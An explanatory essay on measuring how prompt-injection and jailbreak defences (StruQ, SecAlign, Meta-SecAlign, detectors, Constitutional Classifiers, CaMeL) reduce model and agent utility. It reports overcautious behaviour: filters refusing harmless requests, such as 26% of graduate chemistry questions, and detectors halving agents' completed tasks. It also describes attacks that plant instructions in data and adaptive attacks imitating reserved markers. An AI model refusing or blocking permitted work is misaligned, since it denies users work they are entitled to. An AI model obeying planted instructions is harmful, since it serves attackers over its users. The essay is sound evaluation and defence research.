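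A small overall drop in accuracy can hide a much larger one on a rare class. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment in which private training lowered accuracy by 7.07 points on well-represented classes and by 68.07 points on an underrepresented one. If the rare class made up 1% of the test set, the overall loss would be 7.7 points, which would not show that the model had become nearly useless for that class.

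The same paper found that the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy on Adult and Dutch, two tables of personal data. In one comparison, the undefended model was less accurate for women, but private training reduced accuracy more for men. The paper concludes that group size is only one factor, alongside the type of model, the privacy mechanism and how hard each group's data are to learn. A tester therefore has to measure each group's loss rather than predict it from the group's size.

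Later work tried to make the losses more equal across groups. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes methods that clip gradients differently for each group. These methods helped in experiments but come with no guarantee. In PATE, another private method, many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels for a final model. The survey cites a finding that PATE affects groups less unequally than DP-SGD at a similar level of privacy.

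*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proposes drawing training examples from small groups more often, which narrowed the gap between groups on every dataset at the same ε. The paper describes the effect on overall accuracy as mild, but on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy was about 8 points lower than with ordinary DP-SGD for ε between 2 and 12. The loss was larger on iNat, a collection of wildlife photographs. Detecting both effects requires measuring overall accuracy as well as the gap between groups.

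Measuring groups separately takes more test data than most benchmarks have. If a group has 100 test images and the two models disagree on 10 of them, the interval for its accuracy loss is about ± 6 points. A 5-point loss in such a group could go undetected, so a tester who cares about a small group has to collect more examples of it before running the comparison.

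## How to measure answer quality in a defended language model

One accuracy score can't cover all the tasks a language model performs. This matters most for defences that change the model itself, because the change can affect every task.

StruQ and SecAlign are two well-known defences of this kind. Both use reserved markers to separate the user's instruction from the data, then fine-tune the model to ignore any instructions in the data. StruQ trains on contaminated inputs paired with the correct answer to the user's instruction. SecAlign also shows the model the answer the attacker wants, as something to avoid. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, train the model to minimise

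−log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*)/π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*)/π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] ).

Here *x* is a contaminated input, *y*₊ is the answer to the user's instruction, and *y*₋ is the answer to the planted one. π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Training makes *y*₊ more likely relative to *y*₋, while the comparison with π₀ discourages large changes to the model. Every training input contains an attack, so a separate test is needed to check whether the model still performs well on inputs without one.

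### Win rate and absolute utility

Jia and colleagues distinguish two ways of scoring such a model. Its win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually a strong language model, prefers its answer to that of a reference model. Its absolute utility is its average score against known correct answers:

absolute utility = (1/*N*) Σ *U*(model's answer, correct answer),

where *N* is the number of prompts and *U* is a measure suited to the task, such as accuracy for multiple-choice questions.

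Win rates are useful for open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter, where nobody can list the correct answers. But they depend heavily on the reference model. Suppose a perfectly reliable judge gives three models' answers these marks out of 10.

| Prompts | Old reference model | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The undefended and defended models each beat the old model on 80 prompts and lose on 20, so both have a win rate of 80%. But the defended model never gives a better answer than the undefended one. In a direct comparison, with ties counted as half a win, its win rate is 10%.

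Direct comparisons can exaggerate a loss, though. If the defended model's answers to the 80 prompts deserved 7.9 marks instead of 6, the judge would still prefer the undefended model every time, and the win rate would still be 10%. A win rate measures how often answers get worse but not by how much, so absolute utility is worth reporting as well.

### StruQ and SecAlign compared with the undefended model

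Chen and colleagues used 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the reference. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct both had win rates above 70%. SecAlign did not lower either one. StruQ lowered the Llama model's win rate by about 4.5 points and left the Mistral model's roughly unchanged. This kind of test can detect severe damage, as it did on another model when the BIPIA defence cut the win rate from 62.94% to 32.29%.

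Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison for the Llama models, using the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference. They also measured absolute utility on two benchmarks. OpenPromptInjection has 700 prompts from seven language tasks, and MMLU-PI has 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Win rate against undefended | OpenPromptInjection | MMLU-PI |
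|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| StruQ | 21.60% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| SecAlign | 36.42% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Both defences make the model worse on every measure, but which one does more damage depends on the measure. The judge rates SecAlign's answers above StruQ's, while StruQ scores higher on OpenPromptInjection.

The original SecAlign paper also compares the defended models directly with the undefended one, using SEP, a set of about 9,100 prompts. StruQ's win rate against the undefended model was 18.9% and SecAlign's was 46.6%, where 50% would mean equal quality. The two teams agree that StruQ makes answers much worse, and differ mainly on SecAlign.

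Jia and colleagues also found that the defences gave less protection than the original papers reported. Those papers had relied mainly on one planted instruction, "Print exactly Hacked!". Jia and colleagues planted many different tasks and scored how well the model carried them out. A simple handwritten attack scored at most 0.14 against either defence, compared with about 0.5 against the undefended model. An attack that uses the model's gradients to optimise the text around the planted instruction scored 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign on OpenPromptInjection. An adaptive version that imitates the reserved markers raised these scores to 1.00 and 0.46, and scored 1.00 and 0.88 on MMLU-PI. The gradient attacks used only 50 and 25 test cases, but the scores against StruQ are too high to be due to chance.

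The accuracy results come only from Llama 3 models, so they may not hold for other model families. MMLU-PI has only 200 questions, so its estimate of the accuracy loss is imprecise. The OpenPromptInjection score averages accuracy with measures of word overlap, so a fall of 0.11 doesn't mean 11 more wrong answers per hundred.

### Separating the defence from the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model worse even when the training data contains no attacks. Meta had already tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own data, and further training on a cheaper public dataset may undo some of that work. If *U*₀ is the score of the original model, *U*_c that of a control fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data, and *U*_d that of the defended model, then

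*U*₀ − *U*_d = (*U*₀ − *U*_c) + (*U*_c − *U*_d).

The first bracket is the effect of any fine-tuning on this data, and the second is the effect of the defence.

In an appendix, Jia and colleagues report an experiment with a control model fine-tuned only on clean data. The models start from the base version of Llama-3-8B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions.

| Model built from Llama-3-8B | Win rate against control | OpenPromptInjection | MMLU-PI |
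|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| StruQ | 48.04% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| SecAlign | 55.03% | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The defences lower absolute utility by 0.03 to 0.05 relative to the control, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 in the first experiment. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning caused much of the larger loss, but doesn't prove it, because the two experiments start from different models. Neither experiment fine-tunes Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself on the same harmless data, which would test this explanation.

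The control is a better match for StruQ than for SecAlign. StruQ replaces the ordinary fine-tuning stage, whereas SecAlign adds another stage of training to the finished control. A matched control for SecAlign would also go through that extra stage, with harmless examples in place of the attacks.

Jia and colleagues object to relying on this kind of control, because a defended model and its control can be equally poor. In their figures, a buyer who chooses the StruQ model built from Llama-3-8B over Meta's Instruct model loses 0.11 in answer quality on OpenPromptInjection. The defence accounts for 0.04 of this loss, and the other 0.07 is the gap between Meta's model and the control.

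### What the follow-up found

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of SecAlign's inventors, confirmed that the defence can seriously harm answer quality. The researchers applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, and tested it on eight benchmarks. They then changed the training method and tested the new version, also called Meta-SecAlign, in the same way. The last two columns show the points lost relative to the undefended model.

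| Benchmark | What it tests | Undefended | SecAlign loss | Meta-SecAlign loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 86.3% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder knowledge questions | 67.7% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 85.2% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 50.0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| AlpacaEval2 | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 44.2% | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| SEP | Win rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62.1% | 10.5 | 1.7 |
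| AgentDojo | Tasks that need software tools | 59.8% | 53.6 | −24.7 |
| WASP | Tasks on websites | 62.2% | 16.3 | 2.7 |

With SecAlign, the model completed only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, although it had lost almost none of its knowledge. It failed because SecAlign's training data always placed the planted instruction at the end of the input, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's request, which follows a list of general rules for the agent. When asked to adjust a rent payment, for example, a model trained this way returned an empty answer. The original paper had noted that its tests used only one instruction at a time, so the effect of several legitimate instructions was unknown.

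Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and replaces the old training answers, which came from text-davinci-003, with the undefended model's own answers. Its largest loss on the 70-billion-parameter model is 2.7 points on WASP, or one task out of 37. On four other models, the largest loss is 3.1 points on GPQA Diamond, or about six questions out of 198.

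The Llama model's gain of 24.7 points on AgentDojo is probably not a general benefit of the defence, since the three other models tested lost 1.0 to 2.1 points. The undefended Llama model often failed to produce a usable command or repeated the same commands in a loop, and the defended model did so less often. Chen and colleagues could not determine why the Llama model had these problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data might have fixed them equally well, and a control experiment would test this.

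A single average would misrepresent both versions. The mean of Meta-SecAlign's eight losses is −2.2 points, an apparent improvement, although the model scores lower on six of the eight benchmarks. Weighting by the number of test items instead hides SecAlign's collapse. AgentDojo and WASP supply 134 of the 42,919 items, so SecAlign's loss of 53.6 points on AgentDojo adds only about 0.12 points to its weighted average loss. Chen and colleagues use this weighting to plot utility against the strength of Meta-SecAlign. Utility stays between roughly 74% and 75% along the curve, but with these weights it would hardly change even if the model became useless as an agent.

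### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Easy tests can hide damage to a language model, just as MNIST can for image classifiers. In *PIArena*, a platform for testing prompt-injection defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran ten undefended models on questions about short passages. All ten, from a model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5, scored 0.99 or 1.0. One reason is that the judge was instructed to assess only whether a response completed the task, not whether it was correct. A defence could make many answers wrong without affecting this score. The test still catches larger failures, such as that of SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, which scored 0.84.

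A test that is too hard also hides any accuracy lost to a defence. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), Meta-SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter version and its undefended counterpart each completed 2 of 40 harmless AgentDojo tasks. The measured loss is zero, but the undefended model's score was too low to fall much. In one failed task, it wrote a plan in ordinary prose when the software expected a structured command. Attacks never succeeded against either model, probably because the models also struggled to carry out the attackers' instructions.

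A benchmark is useful if the undefended model does well on it but not perfectly. The tester should therefore run the undefended model first and drop any benchmark on which it scores close to zero or full marks. For multiple-choice questions, guessing scores an average of 25% with four options, so that replaces zero as the minimum.

### Losses that come from the test

The baseline also has to be the same model without the defence. Across 13 datasets, Geng and colleagues report an average utility of 0.74 with no defence and 0.58 with SecAlign++. The gap is widest for code completion, where the scores are 0.61 and 0.22. But the undefended scores come from Qwen3-4B, whereas the SecAlign++ models released by its inventors are built on Llama, so some of the apparent loss is probably due to differences between Qwen and Llama. The platform's AgentDojo comparison has a similar problem, because its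 undefended model is GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released for others to fine-tune.

The wording and layout of the prompt can affect measured answer quality more than the defence does. Chen and colleagues warned in the original paper that performance may drop unpredictably if a tester departs from the format used in training. Meta tells developers using the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign to use the model's own template and to put untrusted text in a separate input field. A tester who gives the defended and undefended models the same plain text may be measuring the effect of the wrong format.

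Even the undefended model's score can vary widely between papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 72.0% on MMLU in the Meta-SecAlign paper but 41% in *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The apparent effect of the defence changes too, from a loss of 0.3 points on MMLU in the first paper to a gain of 9 points in the second, where Meta-SecAlign scores 50% and also beats the undefended model on all five other tasks. Since the undefended model can get 72%, its score of 41% probably means that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form, and the fine-tuning may have corrected this.

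The same problem may explain part of the dispute over SecAlign. Jia and colleagues measured a loss of 11 points on 200 MMLU questions, while the follow-up measured a loss of 0.3 points on all 14,079, using a retrained SecAlign model based on Llama 3.1. The undefended model in Jia and colleagues' test scored only 45%, so that test may also have measured how well the models follow the answer format. The follow-up's SEP results, in which SecAlign lowered the smaller model's win rate by 7.3 points, fit this explanation. SecAlign most likely removes little knowledge but makes the model noticeably worse at following instructions.

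Small changes to the prompt affect agents' results too. Chen and colleagues normally repeat the user's request after each piece of retrieved text. Meta-SecAlign's gain on AgentDojo is 24.7 points with this reminder and 16.5 without it.

### What a judge rewards

Chen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval2's ranking of models and a ranking based on human votes. This is strong evidence that AlpacaEval2 can substitute for human judgement in separating good models from poor ones, but weaker evidence that it can detect a small change in one model, because a ranking of very different models mostly reflects large differences.

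Chen and colleagues' experiments with different training data show how much a win rate can differ from other measures. All the models below are versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the win rate is measured against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Position of planted text, source of answers | Win rate | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 44.2% | 67.7% | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| Always last, model's own answers | 43.2% | 59.9% | 38.9% | 15.5% |
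| Varied, model's own answers | 44.7% | 67.6% | 48.0% | 84.5% |
| Varied, text-davinci-003 | 40.6% | 68.1% | 50.5% | 15.5% |
| Varied, GPT-5 | 45.5% | 67.3% | 49.5% | 57.7% |

In the second row, the win rate falls by only 1 point, but the model loses 7.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 44.3 on AgentDojo. The reference model in that row is much stronger than text-davinci-003, so using a stronger reference doesn't solve the problem by itself.

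By contrast, the win rate of the model trained on answers from text-davinci-003 falls by 3.6 points, although its scores on the two knowledge tests rise slightly. On SEP, which has many more prompts, its win rate falls by 7.4 points. The judge may score the older model's style lower, or the answers may be less thorough and therefore less helpful to users. A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking people to compare a sample of the answers, or by having both models rewrite their answers in a common style and length before the judge compares them.

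Every row except the first describes a defended model, so the table also shows how much the scores depend on details that have little to do with security. Replacing GPT-5's answers with the model's own raises the AgentDojo score by 26.8 points and makes attacks less successful. A large drop in score for one version of a defence is therefore weak evidence that the basic idea greatly reduces answer quality.

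General benchmarks may also miss damage specific to a defence. For example, a model trained to ignore instructions in its data might be unable to edit or translate a sentence that is itself an instruction. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking for concise rewrites of 804 such sentences. The undefended model rewrote 19.8% correctly, often obeying the sentence instead, while the defended model, Meta-SecAlign, rewrote 78.9% correctly. A similar test with a few harmless requests, each placed after several legitimate instructions, could have revealed SecAlign's shortcut before its release.

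## How to count false alarms, refusals and unfinished tasks

Some defences put a filter around the language model and leave the model itself unchanged. Testing only the model's answers would show no loss, even though the filter blocks some harmless requests. Testers measure these false alarms with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags as attacks. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the filter misses.

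### How a good ranking score can hide a useless filter

Many papers on detectors also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a filter blocks texts that score above a threshold, and the AUC doesn't depend on where the developer sets that threshold.

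Suppose a filter gives harmless texts scores between 0.60 and 0.80 and attacks scores between 0.85 and 0.95. The AUC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the filter blocks everything, and with a threshold of 0.9 it misses about half of the attacks. Only a threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 separates the two groups completely, and a developer who tuned the filter on other texts cannot know that.

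Jia and colleagues found both kinds of failure in published detectors. Meta's PromptGuard is a small language model fine-tuned to classify text. Attention Tracker checks whether a model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to an instruction in the data.

| Detector | Benchmark | AUC | False positives | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | OpenPromptInjection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
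| PromptGuard | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

PromptGuard catches every attack on OpenPromptInjection because it flags nearly everything, including about 620 of the 700 harmless texts. Attention Tracker's scores separate the attacks in MMLU-PI from the harmless texts almost perfectly, but it misses most of the attacks at its threshold. Jia and colleagues therefore ask for the rates of both false alarms and missed attacks at the threshold in use. A better threshold would prevent most of these errors if the developer had suitable texts to set it with. Developers should choose the threshold on a validation set, as they would any other setting.

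Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way as AUC. The OpenPromptInjection test has 4,900 contaminated texts and only 700 harmless ones, so PromptGuard classifies about 89% of all texts correctly, and about 89% of its alarms are real, even though it blocks nearly nine in ten harmless texts.

The false positive rate also depends heavily on the kind of text the filter reads. Geng and colleagues used their PIArena platform to run four detectors on harmless questions about different kinds of text. A flagged question gets a standard rejection message, so the whole answer is usually lost when the alarm is false. The table shows average utility without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

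| Dataset | No defence | DataSentinel | PromptGuard | Attention Tracker | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (short passages) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MS MARCO (search results) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Passage Retrieval (long texts) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| LCC (code) | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 13 datasets | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

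DataSentinel blocks about 1% of the questions on SQuAD v2 and about 92% on Passage Retrieval. Testing only on short passages would not have revealed this difference. Attention Tracker, which raised no false alarms in Jia and colleagues' tests, blocks every question about the MS MARCO search results.

The PromptGuard filter loses no accuracy on Passage Retrieval because it does nothing there. The two simpler attacks in the study succeed 59% and 17% of the time, exactly as often as with no defence. PIGuard has the lowest average accuracy loss, 0.02, but lets through 22% to 79% of attacks, depending on the type.

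### False alarms when attacks are rare

Benchmarks usually contain many attacks, while ordinary traffic may contain very few. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter detects 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million requests, the filter catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

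In general, if *q* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the filter detects and *f* its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

The next table keeps *q* and *d* as in the example and changes only *f*.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 889,911 | 0.01% |
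| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49.7% |

The effect of these alarms depends on what happens after each one. If people spend two minutes reviewing each alarm, the 1% filter creates about 337 hours of work to find 99 attacks. If the filter blocks requests automatically, it blocks 101 harmless requests for every attack it stops. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than 101 unnecessary refusals, assuming every attack would have succeeded without the filter. An attack that obtains instructions for making a chemical weapon clearly does that much harm, but one that produces a rude product summary probably doesn't.

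Showing that a false positive rate is low also takes a large test set. If a filter raises no false alarms on *n* harmless inputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The rate could therefore be as high as 0.43% after no false alarms on 700 texts, or 1.5% after none on 200. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms.

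### Refusals on test sets and in real traffic

Companies that run chatbots can measure false alarms on real conversations. The best-documented case is a set of filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful information it would normally withhold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

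In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts against the prototype, no participant found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, not this version. The false positive rate also depends on how much content the defence covers. When the developers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of forbidden content, the rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

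According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, the 0.38-point rise was not statistically significant. That verdict is probably too kind to the filter. The rise amounts to 19 conversations out of 5,000, and a filter can add refusals but not remove any. If both systems handled the same conversations, all 19 changes go in one direction, and the paired formula gives an interval of 0.21 to 0.55 points. The published error bars ignore this pairing. (If the model wrote new answers for each system, some of its own refusals would also have changed by chance.)

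The same filters block very different shares of other harmless requests.

| Harmless requests | Blocked by the filters |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry exam questions (MMLU) | 1.50% |
| Everyday chemistry questions to a chatbot (WildChat) | 3.4% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |

The first figure is low mainly because most conversations aren't about chemistry. If one request in 1,000 were a graduate-level chemistry question, blocking 26% of those questions would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. A chemist could find the product close to useless while the overall rate barely changed. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the 26% is partly due to the limited ability of the small model they used.

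Some test sets, such as OR-Bench, consist of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Nearly every item tests the boundary that the filter has to draw, so these sets are an efficient way to compare two versions of a filter. But their designers decide how many difficult requests to include, so a 5% refusal rate on OR-Bench doesn't predict how many users will get a refusal. Sharma and colleagues seem to have allowed for this when they set their thresholds. They accepted up to 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench but only 0.5 on longer WildChat conversations.

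Real traffic has the right mix of requests, but it isn't labelled. A refusal rate includes both correct refusals and false alarms, and someone has to read the flagged conversations to separate them. Outsiders usually can't repeat the measurement. People who keep getting refusals may also stop asking or leave, and a later measurement would then show fewer false alarms even though the filter had not improved.

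### Did the next generation refuse less?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computing. A very small classifier, called a probe, uses signals that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. If the probe marks an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier examines the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. Over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms therefore led to a refusal, and the rest only added computing time.

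Anthropic's accompanying post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. However, the research paper also lists refusal rates for four systems in one table, where the improvement is much smaller.

| System | Refusals in real traffic | Computing, relative to the older filters | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
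|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 0.073% | 100% | 0.0187 |
| One filter reading question and answer together | 0.038% | 150% | 0.0089 |
| Small filter, then a large one | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a large filter | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The 0.38% figure came from a different filter, which had other thresholds and a different list of forbidden content and was used with an older model. The final system's clearest advantage is how little computation it needs. Its robustness also looks better, but that figure is based on one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts.

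The table also shows that the refusal rate on one collection of conversations poorly predicts the rate on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations each. In production, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

Anthropic also reports that the added computing fell from 23.7% to about 1%, but these percentages have different denominators. The first is for filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computing, so a fair comparison would use the same guarded model for both.

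Screening in stages also has a drawback. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that the strong classifier checks only the traffic that the lightweight first screen flags, so it never checks an attack that the first screen misses. According to the same paper, OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its more compute-intensive safety model should assess.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

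A false alarm can lead to a weaker answer instead of a refusal. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a query, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. The user then loses only the difference in quality between the two models. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledges that some of the flagged requests are harmless.

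That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, which is a rate per query. If a session has 20 queries and each has the same independent chance of being flagged, flagging 5% of sessions corresponds to flagging about 0.26% of queries. A rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 1% of such sessions, so a report should always give the unit.

Fable also offers a rare chance to measure how safeguards affect difficult work, because Anthropic releases the same model to vetted organisations as Mythos, with fewer restrictions. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic put both in one benchmark table for the first time with version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A footnote attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo says the tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

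This comparison is close to controlled because Fable and Mythos share the same weights. But Mythos also has safeguards, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes as more permissive, so the 5.1 points measure only the effect of Fable's extra restrictions. The card also confirms that Fable's classifiers will still block some benign uses, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

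A gap of 5.1 points can mean that the safeguards flagged more than 5.1% of tasks. Suppose the full model solves 90% of the flagged tasks and the fallback model solves 60%. Each flagged task then reduces the number of successes by 0.3 on average, so a gap of 5.1 points implies that the safeguards flagged 17% of tasks. Command-line work probably triggers a cybersecurity filter more often than ordinary conversation does, so the result is weak evidence about the average user. Some of the gap may also be due to chance.

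Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as one underlying model, so the same subtraction is possible, with the same limits, on any benchmark with scores for both.

### Tasks that agents finish

Testers usually score an agent's many-step work by whether it completed the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), a study of filters for agents, defines two such measures. Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. It corresponds to clean accuracy, so it is the right basis for measuring the cost of a defence. Utility under attack is the share it completes when the data contain planted instructions. Both should be reported with the attack success rate, which can be low merely because the agent is weak.

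AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, measures all three. It tests an agent that uses software tools in four simulated settings: a bank, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an office. In each of the 949 attack tests, the agent works on an ordinary request and a tool returns text containing a planted instruction. Automatic checks then determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

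The table shows some of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results with GPT-4o as the agent. The sanitizer is a language model that rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads it.

| Defence | Completed, no attack | Cost (points) | Completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | – | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | −2.5 | 67.3% | 27.8% |
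| Injection detector | 41.5% | 41.5 | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Limiting the available tools | 73.1% | 9.9 | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 8.9 | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 29.4 | 54.5% | 0.0% |

The detector halves the number of completed tasks even when there is no attack. The sanitizer lowers task completion by 8.9 points without an attack but raises it by 19.1 points under attack. If only completed tasks mattered, the sanitizer would be worth using only when at least 32% of tasks came under attack, and CaMeL only when at least 87% did. At any realistic attack rate, the case for these defences depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

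CaMeL protects the agent through system design. A privileged model interacts with the trusted user, while a quarantined model with restricted powers handles untrusted text. A custom interpreter then permits only the actions that a written policy allows. Because of this design, an attack barely changes the share of tasks completed. CaMeL also uses 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model reads) as the undefended agent.

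The loss of 29.4 points is uncertain, and part of it may come from differences between the two teams' set-ups. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured the undefended score themselves but could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used the published ones, which have a margin of about 10 points.

Policies also create false alarms. Liu and colleagues note that a policy that is too strict blocks legitimate actions and may drive users away, while one that is too loose leaves the system open to attack. They add that this kind of defence doesn't suit tasks such as summarising reviews, where the model takes no action that a policy could block.

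### What counts as a completed task

It can be hard to tell whether a defence caused an agent to fail a task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the sanitizer raised no false alarms. They examined nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the sanitizer when there was no attack. In two, the sanitizer had removed information that the agent needed. They attribute the other seven to mistakes by the agent, and conclude that most of the loss is random variation. But random variation should also lead the agent to complete some tasks more often with the sanitizer, and they don't report how many. Without that count, we can't rule out that the sanitizer caused most of the 8.9-point loss.

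Benchmarks can also miscount completed tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some planted instructions in AgentDojo overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill it has to pay. No agent could complete these tasks, however well it resisted the attack. Some of the checks for task completion are also too strict. In one task, the agent has to send someone a summary, and it fails if the recipient gets more than one message. Correcting these problems raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% in one test.

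Agent Security Bench has the opposite flaw. An agent gets full marks for calling the right tools, whatever it does with them, so it can get a perfect score by calling every available tool.

InjecAgent, a third benchmark, doesn't measure utility. An injection detector reduced the success rate of its stronger attacks from 3.8% to 0%. On τ-bench, where agents handle realistic conversations, a detector also stopped every attack, but the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. InjecAgent can't measure a loss like this, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using it for security evaluations.

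False alarms do much more harm in long tasks. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tool outputs and a task needs 20 of them, about 18% of harmless tasks will have at least one false alarm. A rate that seems tolerable for single questions can therefore be too high for an agent.

Researchers disagree about how to score a task that a detector stops during an attack. Geng and colleagues leave the cell empty because they consider utility meaningless when the system gives no answer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues count the task as not completed, which is why the detector in the table above scores 21.1%. The second approach better measures what users lose, because someone whose bill is still unpaid has lost something even if the detector was right to stop the task. An empty cell also makes a detector hard to compare with a sanitizer, which can remove the attack and let the agent finish.

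A simple completion rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent that refuses to book a trip leaves the user where they started, while one that stops after paying for the flight may leave them with a ticket they can't use. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that benchmarks also measure partial success. Testers could go further and record whether each run ended in a refusal, a false alarm partway through, a timeout or a wrong result.
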